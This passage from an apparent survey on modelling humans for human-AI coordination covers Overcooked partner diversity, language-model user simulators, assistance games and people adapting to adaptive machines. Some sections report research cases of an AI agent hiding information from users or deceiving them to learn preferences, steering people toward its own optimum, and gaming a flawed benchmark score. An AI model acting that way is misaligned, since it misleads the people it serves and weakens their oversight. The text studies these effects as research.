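Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though their preference for it over the imitation-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). Two patterns in the play records may explain these results. People rarely moved, which agents trained only with skilled partners hardly ever experience. People also used both pots about equally, as did the Fictitious Co-Play agent, while the other agents strongly favoured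 one pot.

The comparison puts human data at a disadvantage that is easy to miss. The imitation model learned from about 6,000 recorded actions per kitchen, a third as many as in the earlier study. The result therefore shows that a varied population can beat a model learned from a small amount of human data, but not that it can beat a good human model.

A population of simulated users is a human model whose users differ by seed and skill level instead of by goal. The training process determines how much weight each kind of user gets. In the lifting game, 68% of gradient-learning runs from random starts ended at Joint. An AI agent trained against the finished learners would expect its partner to be at the crate 68% of the time, so it would go there too. But that figure describes a learning algorithm, and nobody has measured how often people go to the crate.

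Hu and Sadigh object that population methods work only if the training algorithm happens to produce policies close to the ones people prefer. Training the agent on every possible policy doesn't solve the problem either. In their game with five balls, an agent trained for all 120 possible codes would still need many rounds to work out which one its partner was using, and the partner might change codes in the meantime to accommodate the agent.

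### Overcooked with people in 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that much of the benefit of varied partners comes from the situations they create. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent partly on states that an unfamiliar partner might cause. They concluded that poor coverage of states explains most failures with new partners in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a test of coordination. Their replacement includes tasks where covering all the states isn't enough, because the players must also agree on a protocol during play.

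*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains a single agent with copies of itself instead of varied partners, in kitchens randomly generated from about 10¹⁷ possibilities. When playing with people, the agent achieved higher cooperation scores than agents from population-based training, and participants rated it above the leading methods.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both the partner and the environment in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They count more than 700 papers on coordinating with new partners in Overcooked, almost all of which vary only the partner. Their method, CECP, trains a population of partners by self-play across many kitchens and then freezes it. The AI agent then trains with these partners, also across many kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state, which it can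 do well only by anticipating its partner's actions.

In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, an agent trained with only varied locations scored about half as much as CECP. Varying the environment had not prevented self-play agents from forming private conventions.

The human test had 73 participants, who played a short game with each of six agents. CECP scored highest in both kitchens tested, and participants found it the most adaptable. It had never trained in those kitchens, although four of the other five agents had trained in exactly those. None of the six had learned from human data, so the study doesn't show whether a good imitation of people would have added anything.

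*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also trains varied partners, by penalizing them for coming near certain states so that they have to find other ways to do the task. In a game where four agents must reach four different destinations, the method scored 982 with copies of itself and 957 with independently trained agents, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 and 236. Kang and colleagues also report strong results with people in Overcooked. However, the partners keep learning alongside the AI agent, so the method is only partly two-stage and the agent no longer has a fixed target to learn against.

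All these frozen partners follow one rule throughout a game, while people change what they are doing. *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate AI policy for each of a few subtasks, such as filling pots or delivering soup. During play, the agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the partner's current subtask from recent actions and switches to the matching policy. With scripted partners who changed subtasks, it did much better than an agent trained against a single imitation, but it had the advantage of having trained with the same kind of scripts. Real people also shift roles gradually. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), they delivered more of the dishes themselves as they gained experience with an AI partner, although the team's score stayed the same.

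Varied training partners can thus replace human data in a small kitchen game where both cooks have the same known reward. This approach is less promising for conversation, because nothing would lead programs trained only with one another to develop English. A simulated user therefore has to learn its language and habits from people.

### Simulated users for language models

An assistant built on a language model can train with a second language model that plays the user. Most simulators are ordinary chat models instructed to act as a person who wants, say, a shorter version of a text. A more realistic version may start from a real user's first message or give the simulator a personality trait, such as impatience. The alternative is to fine-tune a model on messages that people wrote, which is behaviour cloning for conversation.

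*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared these options by training otherwise identical assistants, each against a different simulator. Every simulator used the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the assistants had 3 billion parameters. Only the simulator had access to the user's goal. Two other language models graded each conversation, which lasted at most five exchanges, and the assistant learned from their grades.

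The first column of results shows how often each assistant beat the original one on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The other two columns show each assistant's grades, out of 100, with two of the simulators.

| Simulator in training | Wins against original | Grade with role-played user | Grade with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
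| Role-play | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-play, real first message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-play with personalities | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

With the plain role-played user, all four trained assistants look equally good. The differences appear only when the user behaves more like a person.

Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. People chose the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator over the original 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with plain role-play 57.3% of the time. They chose the role-play assistant over the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, even though it had gained 20 points in training.

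Using a larger model for the fine-tuned simulator raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%, but a larger model made no significant difference to role-play. The benefit was largest for open-ended work such as creative writing and absent for mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

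In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated users differ from people. They gave 165 airline and shopping tasks to 451 participants and 31 simulators, with the same AI agent always acting as customer service. They combined similarity in style, information given, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

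The simulators were too easy to serve. The agent completed up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with people. People wrote things like "I need help with a return" and left the agent to ask for the order number, while simulators tended to supply every detail at once. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. An instruction based on these findings made one simulator more human in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

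Zhou and colleagues tested four simulators fine-tuned for human-like behaviour and found that they did worse than most ordinary models, which seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the customer. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A simulated airline customer has to follow a detailed script, and fine-tuning on casual chat can weaken that ability. This matters less in open conversation, where there is little script to follow. A simulator that suits one kind of task should therefore be tested again before it is used for another.

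Simulated users and automatic scores can also be wrong about whether the agent did well. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Training on that score would teach an agent to score well on the benchmark rather than to satisfy people, even if the simulated user were perfect.

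### Suggestions that people can refuse

Often the AI agent can't act at all and can only advise. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, model a user who accepts a suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows their own policy πᵤ. The resulting behaviour is

π(a | s) = α · π_sug(a | s) + (1 − α) · πᵤ(a | s),

where π_sug is the assistant's policy for making suggestions.

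In their example, the user first goes left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, but would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

Suppose the assistant always suggests the best plan. The user accepts the first suggestion with probability α. At the second choice they accept with probability α and earn 1, or choose at random and earn 0 on average. The expected reward is

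α · α + (1 − α) · 0.5 = α² + (1 − α)/2.

This is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and ½. At α = 0.25, the user gets 0.4375, less than with no help, because the assistant has led them to a place where they need its advice but usually ignore it.

The remedy is to apply stage two of the two-stage procedure, with α and πᵤ as the human model. If both are known, the assistant would suggest left here when α is below ½ and right when it is above ½. Dieckow and Murena prove that such suggestions never leave users worse off than they would be acting alone.

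For a new user, the assistant has to estimate both quantities as it goes. The probability that the user takes action a after suggestion â is

α · 1[a = â] + (1 − α) · πᵤ(a | s),

where the bracket is 1 if the user did as suggested and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant thinks α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, and the user would have chosen the suggested action 20% of the time anyway. The user then does as suggested with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. One apparent acceptance raises the assistant's confidence in α = 0.5 from 50% to 68%, and one refusal lowers it to 36%. At each step, the assistant draws several possible users from its current beliefs, computes the best suggestions for each and picks from the average.

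This assistant was tested in a simulated grid with places the user wanted to avoid. When α was 0.3 or less, it clearly beat an assistant that always suggested the best plan. It also did as well as one that knew the user exactly. When each suggestion made the user less likely to accept advice, it learned to save its advice for critical moments. All the users were simulated and fitted the model's general form, so the experiments don't show how well the method would estimate a real person.

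Chess provides some evidence with people. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a model on large numbers of online games to predict both a player's next move and the likely result if the player continued alone. The assistant can replace a few of the player's moves. It scores a replacement a by

Δ(s, a) = Qₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s),

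the expected gain if the human plays the rest of the game. A strong chess engine assumes perfect play afterwards, so its best move may lead to a position that only an engine could handle.

In a study with 20 players and 600 games, these interventions significantly improved the results of weaker and intermediate players. For strong players, they did as well as the engine's moves. The formula is exact for a single intervention. With several interventions, it doesn't account for help the player will get later, so it becomes less accurate as help becomes more frequent.

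### How learned human models fail

**States missing from the data.** A model trained to imitate people may not act sensibly in situations missing from its data, and a new AI agent creates such situations. Carroll and colleagues saw this with an agent that used the human model to plan its moves. When the agent played with the human proxy instead, the pair got stuck in loops and delivered little or nothing, although the same planner did well when it had the correct model of its partner.

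A human model that fails in unfamiliar situations typically predicts held-out records well but freezes, repeats itself or bumps into its partner during joint play. Problems also accumulate over time. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to an unfamiliar situation, only about 2% of 400-step games avoid one entirely. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with the fine-tuned simulated user, the assistant trained with role-play after a real first message fell further behind in longer conversations.

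**The human model may be more cooperative than people.** Joint play then looks smooth, but the success rate drops when people do the same tasks. An agent trained with such a model doesn't ask for missing information, because the simulated user always provides it. In Dieckow and Murena's experiments, the assistant lost most when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. A simulator can be too helpful in some ways and too confused in others and still match people's success rate, so one also has to compare what the users do, such as how often they withhold details or complain.

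**The AI agent can exploit the human model's errors.** Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward, including behavior that works only because the model is wrong. Suppose the storeroom records contain one game in which someone stood in front of the shelves and the human went to the crate. A model trained on these records might go to the crate whenever its way to the shelves is blocked, and the AI agent would then learn to block the shelves, even though a real person would ask it to move.

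This failure gets worse with training: the agent's score with the human model it trains on keeps rising, while its score with an independent model levels off or falls. But testing with a second simulator can miss errors that both simulators share, and using the same grader in training and testing can also hide errors. The assistant trained with plain role-play gained 12 points even when tested with the fine-tuned user, graded by the same language models as in training, but people liked it no better than the original.

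## When the AI agent must learn what the human wants

People's actions help or hinder an AI agent, and they also show it what people want. Someone who knows that the agent is learning from them may act differently to help it learn faster. Computing the human policy first leaves out this change in behavior, so it can lose value even when the human and the AI agent have the same aim.

### Assistance games

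In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the problem that many papers now call an assistance game. It is a Markov game in which both players receive the same reward, R(s, aₕ, aᵣ; θ), where θ describes what the human wants. Chance draws θ at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. The AI agent sees the states and the human's actions but not the rewards, so it has to infer θ from what the human does. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed.

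If the human's policy is fixed, the agent faces a single-agent problem with hidden information, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent can update its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule after each human action, as in the second stage of the two-stage procedure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a problem of this kind. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the AI agent and a rule that gives the human an action for each possible θ. The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns from the resulting action. Because θ is the only private information, the hidden state is just (s, θ), and in some best pair of policies the agent acts only on the current state and its belief about θ.

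Computing such a pair is hard mainly because there are so many rules. With five human actions and 25 values of θ, there are 5²⁵ rules. An AI agent that leads must consider the same number of combinations under the same uncertainty.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an apprenticeship to illustrate the value of teaching. The human acts first while the AI agent watches, and then the agent acts alone. The two make paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. At first the agent considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

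| Product | Human can make | Worth | AI agent can make | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | 2 | 2θ | 90 | 90θ |
| Both | 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 |
| Staples only | 2 | 2(1 − θ) | 90 | 90(1 − θ) |

1. A human who acts as though alone makes paperclips if θ is above ½ and staples if it is below. One of each is as good only at exactly ½.
2. If the agent sees two paperclips, it infers that θ lies between ½ and 1, with an average of ¾. It expects 67.5 from 90 paperclips, which beats 50, so it makes paperclips. By the same reasoning, it answers two staples with 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers θ = ½ and makes 50 of each.
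3. A human who knows this compares the totals, which are 92θ for paperclips, 51 for both and 92(1 − θ) for staples. Making one of each is now best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

At θ = 0.49, for example, a human who makes one of each instead of two staples gives up 0.02 but raises the value of the agent's output from 45.9 to 50. Acting as though alone is therefore not the human's best response to an agent that assumes the human acts that way.

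Averaged over all θ, teaching raises the total only from 69.00 to 69.27, because θ falls in the middle range 11% of the time. The AI agent's policy is the same whether or not the human teaches. The two-stage procedure would therefore find the right policy for the agent here but mispredict what the human does.

Stage one wrongly assumes that it can set what the human expects of the AI agent without knowing how the agent will respond. If the human expects the agent to be absent, to act at random or to do its worst, a demonstration doesn't change what they expect the agent to do, so they see no point in teaching. Teaching helps only if the agent will interpret the demonstration, and its interpretation depends on the human policy it assumes. The human's policy and the agent's interpretation therefore depend on each other, and the procedure avoids this circularity by leaving teaching out.

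The agent can restore the human's teaching by committing to its responses in advance. Suppose it promises to make 50 of each product if the human makes one of each, and 90 of a single product if the human makes only that product. Then even a cautious human compares 51 with 92θ and 92(1 − θ), and teaches the agent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found larger benefits in a simulated navigation task. The human steered a robot across a grid for half of the available time, and the robot then had to collect rewards from a random starting point. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A simulated teacher chose the path τ that maximised

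φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each landmark, φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see from someone with preferences θ, and η is the weight on teaching. In the example they illustrate, this teacher visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after watching the teacher. The teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret the path, which a real person would have to guess.

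### Optimal pairs or realistic humans

Researchers disagree about how to account for the human's teaching when computing the AI agent's policy. One approach computes the best pair of policies for the human and the agent, then gives the agent its policy from that pair. The other holds a realistic human policy fixed, whether or not it is optimal, and computes the agent's best response to it.

The best pair of policies sets an upper limit on what the two can achieve, but it assumes that they have coordinated perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy. In the paperclip game, the players could reverse the natural code, so that two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". This is also an equilibrium, with an average total of 68.28, only 1 less than the natural code. But if the human uses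 the natural code and the agent the reversed one, the average falls to 24.8, below the 51.5 they would get if the agent ignored the human and always made 50 of each. If the computation starts from a human who acts as though alone, it leads to the natural code, because such a person makes what they prefer.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made optimal pairs much easier to compute. Their program works backward through the AI agent's possible plans. Each plan specifies how the agent would respond to every human action, so the program can calculate what a human with each θ would do instead of trying every rule. The human may also follow a Boltzmann policy, but that policy still depends on the agent's plan, so the program can't compute it first.

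In a cooking game used to test the program, the AI agent doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory.

In a version with three ingredients, a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The agent starts with meat. A human who wants soup but acts as though alone may start with bread or meat, which leaves the agent unsure which recipe they want. In the optimal pair, the human makes tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the agent learns from it which recipe to make. The optimal pair always made the right dish, while the pair with a human who acted as though alone failed up to half the time.

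A stranger might make tomatoes as a signal without any prior agreement, but few people would expect a robot to understand that standing still means "sandwich". Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in a small pilot study with people, which they describe as very preliminary.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, treating a teacher as someone who acts as though alone or the reverse. Let H₀ be the human who acts as though alone and R₀ the AI agent's best response. Let H₁ be a human who adapts to R₀ by teaching and does at least as well as H₀ would, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. In any game with a shared payoff U,

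U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer inequalities hold because R₁ is the best response to H₁ and R₀ to H₀. The middle one holds because H₁ improves on H₀ when paired with R₀.

This guarantee is useful for the two-stage procedure, which produces R₀ if stage one leaves out the AI agent. If the human turns out to teach, the pair does at least as well as predicted. An agent that expects teaching has no such protection when the human doesn't teach. The guarantee requires a shared payoff and an accurate H₀. In the delegation game, where interests differed, the human's adaptation cut the agent's payoff from 4 to 0.

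Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations by 60 people on a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. In half of the conditions, people were told that a learner would watch them and that they would receive a bonus based on the learner's score. An agent that assumed people were acting for themselves inferred the safe colours at least as accurately as one that assumed they were teaching, even when they were trying to teach. The difference when people were trying to teach was small and not statistically significant, but the more complicated teaching model had been expected to do better, and it did with simulated teachers.

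Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the simpler model did. Simulating this mixture lowered the accuracy of the agent that expected teaching to 90%, which was still higher than the other agent's. People must therefore also have behaved in ways that neither model captures.

A more predictive human model won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan construct an example with nine observations. People with goal 1 do x₁ twice and x₂ once, and people with goal 2 do x₂ twice and x₃ four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly, and another swaps the frequencies of x₂ and x₃ under goal 2. The second model predicts behaviour worse but gives the true goals a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125, because the agent assumes that both goals are equally common when goal 2 appears twice as often. If the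 agent starts with the correct belief about how common each goal is, the accurate model gives them the higher probability, 0.148 against 0.128. An AI agent that infers goals therefore needs to know how common they are as well as how people pursue them.

These results are more compatible than the dispute makes them seem. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught, about 70% with a rational human who acted as though alone, and about 40% with an imperfect one. Milli and Dragan found that an agent can benefit from teaching without assuming that the human will teach. They suggest making agents easier to teach, which seems safer than training agents to expect a skill that people may not have.

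### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) fixed the human policy in *AssistanceZero* and solved a far larger assistance game than earlier work had attempted. In the game, an AI assistant helps a person build a house in the block-building video game *Minecraft*, from a blueprint that only the person can see. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to both players' reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1 from it.

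They first recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the helper. They then compared eight models of human behaviour. Two used reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with search, so that the simulated person looked ahead but still favoured humanlike moves. The table shows both reinforcement learning models, one imitation model and one model that combines imitation with search.

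| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Trained for reward, with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The human model that used imitation alone predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the model that combined imitation and search did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. This is evidence against relying on a Boltzmann policy in stage one when recordings of people are available.

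Even with the human's policy fixed, standard reinforcement learning failed. An untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building. The best version built 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. The network predicts which block belongs in each cell, predicts what the human will do next, suggests actions and estimates their long-term value. To plan, AssistanceZero tries an assistant action, samples a predicted human response and averages the reward over its guesses about the house. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and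 reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

In the final study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. For helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions compared with working alone. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

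The agent learned from this correction, although the person may only have been fixing a mistake. Ordinary behaviour can therefore be informative enough for a fixed human model to work well. The study didn't include an assistant computed as half of an optimal pair, so it can't show how much value was lost by leaving out teaching. The comparison with imitation is also weaker than the ratings suggest, because the imitator learned from only nine sessions with a human helper.

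### When a helpful agent hides information

In some assistance games, the human can't see everything. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied whether an AI agent with exactly the human's aims would ever hide information from the human in such games. They define an action as interfering with observation if another action would have had the same effects but given the human more information. The agent's reason to interfere depends on how the human chooses actions.

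**An optimal human.** Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of a software package and sees a list of those available. The agent knows which versions will work but can't send a message. Its best policy is to remove the versions that won't work from the list. If the person knows this policy, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that the agent never needs to interfere with what the person sees if it has no private information or can communicate freely.

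Suppose a person looks only at immediate results, and the agent will later have to choose between two kinds of computer for them, one built around graphics processors and one around ordinary processors. Only ordinary computers are available today, but the agent can learn which kind the person prefers by making one of them look like a graphics machine. An optimal human could signal the preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first machine to mean "graphics", but would have to ignore which of today's machines they like better. Letting the person state the preference removes the agent's reason to deceive them.

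**A Boltzmann human.** Suppose a person must choose between two settings. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The agent can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. At β = 1 the person chooses it 98% of the time and averages 3.93. With the manual, they make more mistakes when the difference is only 1 and average 3.86, so the agent withholds the manual.

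At β = 0.5 the result reverses, with 3.71 for the manual and 3.52 for the summary. The switch comes at β ≈ 0.77, so a modest error in estimating β can change whether the agent hides information. The calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The model produces more mistakes only because two options are close in value. An experiment could test whether real people would do better with the summary.

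Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each with a value that is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The human can see the first number, and the agent can see the second for two of the products. The agent can also hide products from the human. If the human chooses almost at random, the agent should hide four products, leaving only one to choose, which raises the average value of the chosen product from 1.00 to 1.21. If the human always picks the visible product with the highest first number, hiding four still gives 1.21, but hiding none gives 1.33 and hiding one gives 1.35. An agent that underestimates people's competence would therefore hide products that they could have chosen well among.

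### Declining to infer goals

Heitzig and Potham avoid estimating what a particular person wants. They argue that people's goals change, that behaviour may not reveal them and that predictions of them are always uncertain. In their view, assistance games depend on a true human utility function that the agent can identify. They hope to derive their agent's set of possible goals from general data about people, so that the agent would not have to model each individual and getting someone's goals wrong would be less risky.

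The paperclip game gives an idea of how much such caution can reduce reward. An agent that maximised average reward but never updated its belief about θ would always make 50 of each, for an average total of 51.5. Learning from a human who acts as though alone raises that average to 69.0. Teaching adds only another 0.27, so almost all the gain comes from drawing some inference, even a crude one.

Heitzig and Potham's agent maximises human power instead of average reward, so it would try to give the person a way to order paperclips or staples. With a reliable button for each, the person would lose little. Ordering becomes harder when there are many options. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were equally likely, specifying one would take about 1,300 yes-or-no answers, while AssistanceZero's assistant could learn many details by watching. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that an agent can be useful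 as well as safe without inferring goals. Their gridworld, which has a single locked door, is too simple to settle this.

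## How people adapt to an adapting machine

The human policies from stage one can respond to what the AI agent has visibly done, but they stay the same when developers give the agent a new policy. In experiments, people change their behaviour when the agent's policy changes, sometimes within seconds.

### Three experiments with a moving bar

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people play a simple game against an adaptive AI agent. Each participant moved a cursor from side to side to choose a number h between −1 and 1. The agent chose a number m, which the participant couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and the instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. The costs of the human and the agent were

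cₕ(h, m) = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

cᵣ(h, m) = ½m² + h² − hm.

Chasnov and colleagues chose these formulas so that different theories predict different outcomes. Putting the predicted actions into the formulas gives the costs in the table.

| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | AI agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
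| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| AI agent's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

With consistent conjectures, each player correctly predicts how the other's action varies with its own and responds optimally to that prediction. Each of the three experiments had a separate group of 20 participants, recruited online.

**Changing the agent's speed.** In the first experiment, the agent repeatedly moved its action a fraction α of the way towards the human's:

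m ← m − α(m − h).

Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates α (0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1), in random order. At α = 0 the agent stayed at −0.2, and the bar was smallest when the human also chose −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. At α = 1 the agent copied the human immediately, so the bar showed cₕ(h, h) = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is smallest at h = 0.2, the outcome when the human leads.

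People's actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led outcome as the machine's adaptation rate rose. At the slowest rate, their actions differed significantly from the human-led outcome but not from the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true. With 20 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove an exact match, but the direction of the shift is clear.

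Participants didn't need to know anything about the agent to lead it. When it reacted almost instantly, they could try a position, look at the bar and keep whatever worked. Chasnov and colleagues note that if participants had instead followed the slope of their own cost as though the agent's action m were fixed, changing the agent's speed would not have changed where the two could settle.

In the second experiment, the agent set its action m to Lh plus a constant, where h was the human's action. It changed the constant slightly between two 20-second trials and compared the results to estimate how the human's action varied with its own. It then chose the slope L that was best given this estimate, and repeated the process ten times.

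The agent began with L = 1. In theory, the human's response then has a slope of −0.2, so the agent raises L to 1.17. This changes the human's slope to −0.35, so the agent raises L again. The process approaches L = 1.35 and a human slope of −0.54, which are the consistent conjectures. The participants' policies moved significantly in this direction, but the change in their actions was not significant.

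This is close to rerunning the second stage of the two-stage procedure with a newly estimated human model each time. Every update was the agent's best response to an accurate estimate, but the shift benefited the human and left the agent worse off. In theory, the agent's cost more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043, because each update does not account for how the human will respond to the new slope.

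**Learning from its own costs.** In the third experiment, the agent tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, compared its own costs and moved L in the direction that lowered them. It didn't estimate the human's policy or costs. If m = Lh, the part of the human's cost that is proportional to h is

(2/15 − (22/75)L) h.

This is zero at L = 5/11, so the human's best choice is h = 0, which minimizes the agent's cost. After ten rounds, people's actions had moved significantly towards 0. The agent's costs were not significantly above their minimum, although its slope still differed from 5/11.

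The participants responded well to the bar throughout, but the agent still steered them to its own optimum. In theory, this raises the human's cost from 0.080 to 0.096, which is still below the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. An agent that treated h as fixed would never find this policy, because copying the human (m = h) is its best response to every fixed h.

These results come from real people, but the setting was favourable because the researchers gave participants a goal and continuously showed them how well they were doing. People who work with an AI agent for months may not see the consequences of their choices until much later, if at all.

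### What people can see

Isa and colleagues tested whether a different display would change the result. Participants usually moved a cursor in two dimensions, and the agent also chose two numbers. On each axis, the human's action was −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and +0.25 at the human-led outcome. Groups of 30 people played 25-second trials with the agent at five speeds.

One group saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. They ended near the Nash equilibrium when the agent adapted slowly (α = 0.001), near the human-led outcome when it adapted quickly (α = 0.1), and about halfway between the two at α = 0.01. Another group saw a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, shaded to show the cost they would have at each nearby position if the agent's action stayed the same. Their actions also shifted as the agent became faster, but were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium than the first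 group's. At α = 0.01, their costs rose instead of falling.

The dots were accurate for the agent's current action, but the agent changed its action in response to the person's. Someone who moved towards the lighter dots was responding to the current action and ignoring the agent's reaction, as a player in a Nash equilibrium does. Extra information can therefore make people worse off if it leaves out how the agent will respond. This result also means that a human model fitted with one display may not predict what people do with another.

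Isa and colleagues found the same effect of speed in a simulation of a much larger game, where the human chose 64 numbers and the agent 128. The simulated human tried two nearby actions, let the agent adjust to each for ten steps, and compared the costs.

People can also settle quickly when they work physically with a robot. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, 20 participants performed a wrist-movement task while a robot estimated their cost functions and assisted them. For a representative participant, the robot's estimates stabilised after about 20 seconds of each two-minute trial.

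### The slower learner can lead

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues explain in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) why speed can determine who leads. If one player updates much more often than the other, it has time to find its best response before the slower player moves again. The slower player therefore sees how each of its choices turns out after the other has reacted, and if it learns from these results, it learns to lead.

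In strategic classification, people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm. For example, spammers might change their emails once a week while the spam filter retrains every few hours. The current filter matters little to them, because it will have changed before most of their emails arrive. They do best by choosing emails that lead to a lenient new filter. If the filter stays the same for months, they do better by finding whatever gets past it now.

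Both sides may prefer that the algorithm moves second. Suppose a lender predicts an outcome from a score x with the formula θx. Honest scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and θ = 1 predicts perfectly. Applicants can all inflate their scores by the same amount μ, up to 2 points. The value of θ that minimizes the squared error is then 1/(1 + μ²), and inflation raises each prediction by μθ.

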